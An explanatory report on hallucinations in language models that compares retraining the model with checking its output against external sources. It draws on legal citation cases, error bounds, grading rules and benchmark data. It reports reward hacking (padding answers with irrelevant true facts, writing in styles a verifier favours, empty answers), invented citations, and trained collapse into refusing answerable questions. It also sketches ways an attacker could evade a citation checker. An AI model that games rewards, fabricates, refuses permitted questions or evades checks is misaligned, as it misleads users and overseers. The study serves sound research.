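# Fixing a language model's behaviour or checking its output against external ground truth

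## The two strategies and how to compare them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. There are two broad ways to deal with hallucinations. In an internal fix, developers change the model so that it errs less often. In an external check, someone leaves the model as it is and tests its output against something outside it, such as a document, a program or a list. The same options exist for models that take actions, like running a command or installing software, where the error is a wrong action.

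In a well-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents on the time limit. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, page 1339), supposedly a 2019 federal appeals decision. The judge in Mata's case reports in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) that the appeals court's clerk confirmed no such decision exists.

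An internal fix would train the model to cite less freely and to abstain more often, that is, to answer that it knows of no case. An external check would involve looking up the case the model cites. Schwartz did this. He testified that he could not find the full decision but cited it to the court anyway, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make a case up.

Many more such cases have reached the courts since. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of them, had found 2,334 by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, a fall that Charlotin largely attributes to better models and tools. These correspond roughly to the two strategies, but the case count does not separate their contributions.

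### How training shapes a model

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It learns the form of a legal citation very well, but the pretraining objective never directly scores whether a citation exists.

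Everything after that is post-training. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

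Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's preferences. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations. Then they collect human choices between two answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption about how scores relate to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%.

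The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for the truth. A rater who never looks up citations will reward an invented one as readily as a real one. Training can then lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to publicly available models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because a third of the questions had no correct citation. Naboulsi treats reward hacking as a possible but unproven cause.

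Training has also brought the rate down. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran the same 92 legal drafting prompts through eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

### The definitions

Given an input x, a model with fixed weights assigns each possible output y a probability p(y | x). An internal fix changes the weights, and therefore p, with the aim of making bad outputs less probable. An external check leaves p unchanged and applies a test V(x, y), which equals 1 if the output is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. The verdict should track ground truth, meaning the facts or rules that determine whether an output is right or wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues,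 2026) draws a similar distinction between the model's proposals and the process that decides whether to commit, verify, go back or abstain.

The two strategies can be hard for users to tell apart. If a system keeps drawing outputs until one passes the test, the outputs its users see follow the distribution p(y | x) × V(x, y), rescaled to sum to one. They see fewer errors, as they would after successful training, although the model's weights have not changed.

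Rewording the prompt is neither a fix nor a check, because it changes the input x, but it can still affect the error rate a great deal. Naboulsi found that, with the weights held fixed, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models and lowered it in three of the four base models. An error rate therefore depends on the kind of input as well as the model.

### The parts of a check

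The *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, run by the US non-profit Free Law Project, is a good example to examine. It lets software look up American case citations.

The service's trigger, which starts the check, is a parser that scans a text for anything shaped like a case citation. Statutes, law journals and back-references such as "id." do not start a lookup. Its oracle, the source it checks citations against, is a database of about 18.1 million citations. For each citation the service returns a code: found, not found, more than one match, or unknown series of reports. It looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest as not looked up.

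Coverage is the share of the model's errors that the check can assess. It is limited here because the lookup establishes only that a case exists, and somebody still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point, as Hicks (2026) says on the non-profit's behalf in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The specification gap is the difference between the rule a check enforces and what people want. It is sizeable in this field. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters, in 933 of which a filing relied on a real authority for something it does not support.

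Whether a cited case "exists" depends on what the check compares. The invented *Varghese* opinion cited *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153, but Castel found that the case on that page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. A lookup by number alone would accept *Holliday*, while one that also compares the names would reject it. A check is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks its stated rule. The number-only lookup can be sound and still accept *Holliday*, because its rule is too weak.

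The last part is what happens on failure. A system can:

- reject the output
- retry with a fresh one
- repair the faulty part
- block the action that the output would have set off
- abstain, and tell the user that it has no answer

Free Law Project's service corrects mistyped abbreviations ("US" for "U.S.") and leaves the rest to the caller. Schwartz's lookup had a trigger, an oracle and a correct result, but no action on failure, so it caught no errors.

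### From wholly learned to wholly external

Most working methods mix the two strategies. Here are five of them in rough order, starting with the one that relies most on learned behaviour.

| Method | What is learned | What is external |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All of the behaviour in use | Nothing in use, though people or tests supply the reward beforehand |
| Retrieval: giving the model documents to answer from | Reading the documents and writing the answer | The documents |
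| Tool verification: running a calculator, test suite or proof checker | Writing the output, and often choosing what to submit | The tool's verdict |
| Constrained decoding: removing forbidden tokens before the model picks one | The choice among permitted tokens | The rule about what is permitted |
| Allowlists: permitting only listed items or actions | The request | The list, and the decision to permit |

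Retrieval is hard to classify here because it adds documents to x and relies on the model to use them, but does not by itself test anything. The order of the table can also change with the details of a system. For example, a proof checker that runs on every output relies less on the model than an allowlist the model can edit. When the checker is itself a language model, the check is external to the first model but still learned.

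### Residual error

Suppose a share e of a model's outputs is wrong. A check can rule on a share k of those errors (its coverage), and it catches a share s of the errors it can rule on. Of all outputs, the check then catches e × k × s. Subtracting that from e gives the residual error, the share of outputs that are wrong and still get through:

residual error = e − eks = e(1 − ks)

If e = 5%, k = 0.6 and s = 0.99, the check catches 59.4% of the errors and misses 40.6%, which leaves an error rate of about 2.0%. Training that halves the error rate, with no check, leaves 2.5%. Doing both leaves 40.6% of 2.5%, or about 1.0%. The two reductions multiply, which is one argument for what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, the practice of combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

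In this example, coverage (k) matters far more than accuracy (s). Raising s to 1 would only reduce the error rate remaining after the check from 2.03% to 2.00%. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.8 would reduce it to about 1.0%, as much as halving the model's own error rate would.

The formula assumes that the system withholds whatever the check rejects. (If it retries instead, and the new attempts are as accurate as the old ones, about 2.1% of what users receive is wrong.) It also assumes that training does not change k or s, which is doubtful for citations. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, while for GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105. Niche cases are more likely to be missing from public databases. If halving e also cut coverage (k) from 0.6 to 0.4, doing both would leave 1.5% wrong instead of 1.0%. Coverage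 would have to drop to about 0.19 before the training gain disappeared, so doing both still helps unless coverage falls a lot, but simply multiplying the two effects overstates the benefit.

### The cost of false alarms

When a lookup fails to find an obscure case, either the case is invented or the database lacks it. A system that rejects every such citation will reject some real cases. It can avoid this by treating those citations as undecided, but that lowers its coverage.

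The same check becomes more tiresome to use as the model improves, because a larger share of its rejections are mistakes. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly rejects. These false alarms make up (1 − e)f of all outputs. With e = 5% and f = 2%, false alarms are 1.9% of outputs and correctly caught errors are 3.0%, so about two in five rejections are mistakes. If training halves e, false alarms stay near 2% while caught errors fall to 1.5%, and most rejections are mistakes.

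The value of f varies a lot between checkers. The test set of Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that returned no result in the public database. A checking system built on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while one built on GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25.0%. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a similar problem in a journalist's trial, where genuine cases with only a number from Westlaw, a subscription database, got the same warning as cases the journalist had made up. Such false alarms give users a ready excuse to ignore a true one, as Schwartz did when he explained the missing *Varghese* by saying "Maybe it's unpublished."

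How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Demir scores systems by weighting each wrong citation against each needless review by a person. In the notation used here, if one wrong citation is as bad as w needless reviews, the weighted total is w × e(1 − ks) + (1 − e)f. With the figures above, the check lowers this total once w exceeds about 0.64. This threshold is low, since a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and a needless review takes an extra lookup. Demir knows of no measurement of w for legal research and tries 1, 5 and 10.

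Caution inside a model also makes it decline more questions that it should answer. In Demir's experiment, models had to pick from a list what a cited case had decided, or answer that no option fitted. When the right option was missing, six text-generating models picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option, did so only 30% of the time. But Jev declined to answer 26% of the questions where the right option was present, while none of the six declined more than 8%.

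### What robustness means for each strategy

All these numbers come from tests, and conditions change afterwards. Distribution shift is a difference, which may be harmless, between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows the defence, adjusts to it and looks for inputs that do harm.

Training gives a model a tendency, measured on samples. The tendency holds for inputs that resemble those samples, but inputs can quickly stop resembling them. Recent ChatGPT models had single-digit error rates in the drafting test. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to supply authorities from memory, and on the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. The two results do not conflict, because the tasks and scoring differ, but nobody could have predicted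 the second from the first. An adversary makes failure more likely by choosing the inputs and repeating them. If an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each independent try, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of at least one success.

A sound check guarantees only what its oracle and rule cover. Looking up *Varghese* gives the same result whichever model wrote the citation and however the user worded the prompt. Under distribution shift, the weak point is coverage, as when models start citing cases that the database lacks. An adversary could, for example, tamper with the database so that the check passes citations it should reject (oracle poisoning). An adversary could also avoid triggering the check, perhaps by placing an invented case after the 250th citation and hoping that the calling software ignores the "not looked up" code. Cai and colleagues warn in general terms that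 systems can exploit or overfit their validators.

The easiest way around a rule that cited cases must exist is to cite a real case for something the court never held. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues that these errors matter more as invented cases become easier to catch.

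## Training a model not to invent facts

In May 2025 someone asked the open language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented facts to two causes. Pretraining leads a base model to invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. The benchmarks that developers then train towards give no credit for admitting ignorance. The first cause is statistical, but people choose how benchmarks are scored, so there is room to reduce invented facts by changing the model itself.

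### A floor for base models

Writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. To turn this intuition into a bound, Kalai and colleagues split a finite set of plausible statements into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model's errors cannot come from false statements in its training data.

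Next they define a yes-or-no task, the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A classifier has to say which are which. Any base model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Let m be the share of statements that this classifier mislabels, and let e, as before, be the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong. Then:

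e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts some errors, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of E. If it rejects some valid statements, a share of the training text lies at or below the threshold, and so does the same share of the model's output, give or take δ. The valid statements in that part of the output each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they add up to at most |V|/|E|, and the rest are errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of statement is only half of the test.

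For birthdays, the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the classifier mislabels 10% of birthday statements, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least 19.5% minus δ.

The second correction, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from actual frequencies. It should be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining would already have made that adjustment. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

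The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. A person's name, for example, doesn't help predict their birthday. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text are singletons, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A calibrated base model will still produce dates for these, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

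With u for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the floor is:

e ≥ u − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. So with a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the floor for birthdays is about 19% minus δ. Some calibrated models get almost down to the floor.

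Hallucination is still avoidable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and declines everything else. The bound allows this because neither system imitates the training text, so both have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. To avoid them, a model must stop matching the training text, which post-training makes it do anyway.

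The floor also covers only one source of error. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though it wasn't missing any fact. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Teaching a model to abstain would be a poor way to fix this kind of mistake.

### Grading that rewards a guess

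Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for abstaining. A developer who picks the model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

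p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model maximises its average score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and at 80% it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
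|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty plays the same role as Demir's weight w for a wrong citation, and the values Demir tried (1, 5 and 10) correspond to thresholds of 50%, 83% and 91%.

Others had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a test's instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice, since a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. When the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas different models will be best at different thresholds if it is secret.

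The rule relies on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 95% sure of an invented court case will cite it at any of the thresholds in the table. The rule is also only a way of grading, so a developer still has to find a training method that produces the behaviour it rewards.

### Training on preferences

The first methods for training factuality mostly used preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, without the separate reward model used in ordinary RLHF. For factuality, the better answer is the one with fewer false claims. DPO adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap between the two answers' scores. An answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model is β × log(new probability / old probability), where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift.

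Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they generated ten answers to each training question, ran an automatic fact checker on them and paired the answers with the widest gap in accuracy. They kept only pairs of similar length because accurate answers tend to be shorter, and DPO would otherwise simply have taught the model to write less. Averaged over six benchmarks of long answers, the share of claims that the checker could support rose from 45.0% to 67.8%. However, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

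How much training reduces invented facts depends on the setup. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B, and the share of wrong claims in long answers fell only from 61.9% to 53.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own most accurate answers barely lowered it, to 60.9%. They attribute these results to the training data, which is collected once from the original model and not updated as the model changes. Even the preferred answers contain errors, and training reinforces them.

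### Checking every claim

Reinforcement learning avoids stale data because it scores answers as the model produces them, but long answers are hard to score quickly enough. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each and asks a language model whether the evidence supports it. The original version took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

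Their reward for an answer with T claims, of which F have support, is:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 10/11 = 0.91 on the first term, and one with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41 = 0.73. A model can therefore raise this term by dropping doubtful claims. The "+ 1" prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers, so a single supported claim gets only 0.5.

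Another model wrote the 7,000 training questions, 3,000 of which were used for the initial fine-tuning. In the main version of the model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1), the hallucination rate, or the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, which suggests no loss of helpfulness, though the team did not test mathematics or programming. On biographies, more than half of the claims still lacked support.

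Other versions of the reward show how a model can game it:

| Terms in the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row is by far the best on facts alone, but its answers had filled up with true statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The fact checker cannot detect this kind of reward hacking because every claim is true. Adding a judge of relevance fixed most of the problem here, but the judge is another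 language model, which the trained model may also learn to exploit. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different judge models in training and testing to reduce this risk. They had no human raters, and versions of VeriScore checked facts in both stages.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues simplified the reward. For each training question, they saved up to ten web pages in advance. A program picked the passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer with true but irrelevant facts therefore didn't raise the reward, and it increased the chance of an error. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

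This method reduced hallucination rates more than any other training method tested. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and for short answers, it is the share of questions answered wrongly.

| Model | Long answers | Short answers | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2% | 68.7% | 58.7 |
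| Qwen3-4B, after | 37.7% | 41.9% | 58.2 |

The ability tests cover following instructions, knowledge, reasoning and programming. Training Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward cut its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, from 54.7 to 42.2, while training with the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. These averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team stopped training if a checkpoint's score fell by more than 10% on any ability test.

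Training reduced the number of claims Qwen3-8B made in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), while the number of false claims fell by about three quarters.

On PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many obscure facts, the trained model answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the model guess, it was right as often as before, so it had not lost any knowledge.

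If anything, the model still abstained too little. It was right on 40.2% of the PopQA questions it chose to answer. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it would score below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered.

Because this reward checks only for contradictions, it passes invented claims that the saved pages do not mention. External checks have the same coverage problem. The reward also passes answers that claim nothing. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output has moved from the original's, discourages such empty answers. In runs with a weak KL penalty, the model learned to give answers too short to be useful, and tripling the penalty prevented this. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a factuality score from 0 to 10 brought back another kind of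 gaming, in which the model adopted writing styles that the verifier happened to rate highly.

Both teams used external evidence, but only during training. The finished model answers from memory, without search or a verifier, so it takes less compute to run, but nobody has checked the particular answer a user is reading. More than a third of Qwen3-8B's claims in long answers are still wrong after training, and nothing marks which ones. The model also retains what the web pages contained at the time, including any planted falsehoods, and later training can undo its tendency to abstain.

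### When training teaches a model to refuse everything

The binary reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a right answer, so a model that always abstained would earn the maximum, and only the KL penalty discourages this. A three-valued reward seems safer because a right answer earns more than an abstention. It uses the confidence-threshold rule as a training signal, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ = t/(1 − t) and t is the confidence threshold.

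*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two systems, TruthRL and TIAR, have reduced hallucination with λ = 1 without runaway refusal. But it also proves that this kind of reward can push a model into refusing nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

A model's choice to answer can be represented by a parameter v, where the probability of answering is a = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). If most training questions are too hard, answering loses points on average, so training lowers v. Easy questions partly share this parameter, so the model starts refusing those too. The points available on easy questions and the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its original behaviour, should counteract this. But both effects on v are scaled by a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.008 at a = 0.008 and about 0.00002 at a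 = 0.00002, so they have almost no effect once the model rarely answers.

A collapse into refusing every question is hard to spot on the training curve because it looks like steady improvement. The average reward starts below 0, when the model answers everything, and rises to 0 as the model learns to refuse everything.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short trivia questions and a mixture that made answering everything a losing strategy. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also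 collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 further steps to recover.

The collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, different questions share the same limited signal for whether to answer, and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. TruthRL and TIAR may have avoided it because their training data did not meet the first condition. The experiments cover only one model family, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing in its very first token, which ordinary chatbots do not have to do.

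A second problem arises in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that Chen, Asai and colleagues also used. GRPO draws several answers to the same question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in the group is wrong and all the others are abstentions. After the division, the wrong answer gets the same value whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Once answers become this rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, whatever threshold the designers chose. With λ = 4.5, the model learns to answer above 50% confidence instead of the intended 82%. TruthRL and TIAR avoid this problem too, because at λ = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%.

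As a fix, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is αY + 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, called the Brier score, is lowest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. In use, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold.

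The weight α has to be above 1 so that a model can't score higher by being deliberately wrong. Without this weight, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence scores 0.76 on average, while a model that is deliberately always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the first model scores 1.56 and the second still scores 1.

When the 1.5B model was trained this way on the same mixture, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. The threshold is outside the model and easy to change after training, which is useful when different users need different levels of caution. It is still part of an internal fix, because it applies to a number the model learned to produce and involves no check against a source of truth.

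### What current models do

The most useful regular measurements come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The October 2026 version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer in their own words without tools, so the test measures how accurately they answer from training alone and whether they decline to answer when they lack the information.

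Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score runs from −100 to 100; right answers raise it, wrong ones lower it and refusals leave it unchanged.

A hallucination rate of 11% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all its answers that are false.

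Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Carbon has the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the remaining figures for two of these models follow by arithmetic:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
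|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or no answer | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also guesses far more often, so which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Under ordinary grading, Fable scores nine points higher. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer (t = 0.75), Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

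A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. Argon had a rate of 4% but not one of the top three net scores, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This means the model gave a partial answer or none to 99% of the questions it did not get right, so it may be close to a model that always abstains.

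Models have still improved quickly over the past year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best net score is now 54. Artificial Analysis listed a best accuracy of 57% on one leaderboard from before the October 2026 update, compared with 68% now. The update removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these comparisons probably understate the improvement. They do not show how much of the improvement came from training models to abstain, because developers changed many other things at the same time.

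The benchmark also counts towards a headline ranking, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. In the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has 5%. Carbon scores about 10.3 of the 15 points available on those two parts and Fable about 8.4, so a developer who wants a higher rank on this index has a reason to train a model to abstain.

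## Trained behaviour when conditions change

A score on AA-Omniscience measures how a model behaves on that benchmark's questions. Users ask other questions, facts change, and developers keep training the model or adapt it to new tasks. A trained habit such as admitting ignorance may not persist through all these changes.

### A limit on the extra error

Let P be the mix of questions and right answers in a test, and Q the mix in later use. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines it. If the model stays fixed and its loss on each question lies between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), then:

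error under Q ≤ error under P + TV(P, Q)

When the distribution of cases changes from P to Q, a total probability of TV(P, Q) moves from some cases to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong.

P and Q have to include the right answers because the answers can change while the questions stay the same. A bound that compares only the questions needs an extra term for changed answers. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates one such bound, by Ben-David and colleagues.

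Suppose 80% of a model's inputs in use resemble the test, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are of a new kind, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

Judging by the test alone, the error rate would be 1%. Since the new inputs never came up in the test, the distance is 0.2, and the bound allows up to 21%. The model would get close to that only by failing on every new input. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it makes no assumption about where the errors fall. Developers also rarely know the distance in advance, so the bound is not much use for forecasting.

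Checking whether an item is on a complete list doesn't depend on this distance. If a register holds every real court case and nothing else, none of the accepted citations will be to an invented case, however the mix of inputs changes. Only the share of rejected citations can rise.

If the list has gaps, a system that rejects unlisted items will reject more real cases when users turn to subjects the list covers badly. If the system instead lets unlisted items through as undecided, its coverage varies with the inputs. In the example above, suppose the check catches 90% of the errors on familiar inputs but 40% on new ones. The residual error is 0.8 × 1% × 0.1 + 0.2 × 30% × 0.6, or about 3.7%, compared with 0.1% on familiar inputs alone. Keeping a complete list complete also takes work, because courts issue new decisions every day.

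### Facts that change after training

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured the effect of time by testing models on forecasting questions from before and after their training cutoffs. It told the models to ignore anything they knew about the earlier outcomes. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.11 before the cutoff and 0.24 after it. GPT-5.1's error jumped at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, each at the model's own cutoff. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two sets, so the later questions were only slightly harder. Testing the models only on the earlier questions would have underestimated their later error by more than half.

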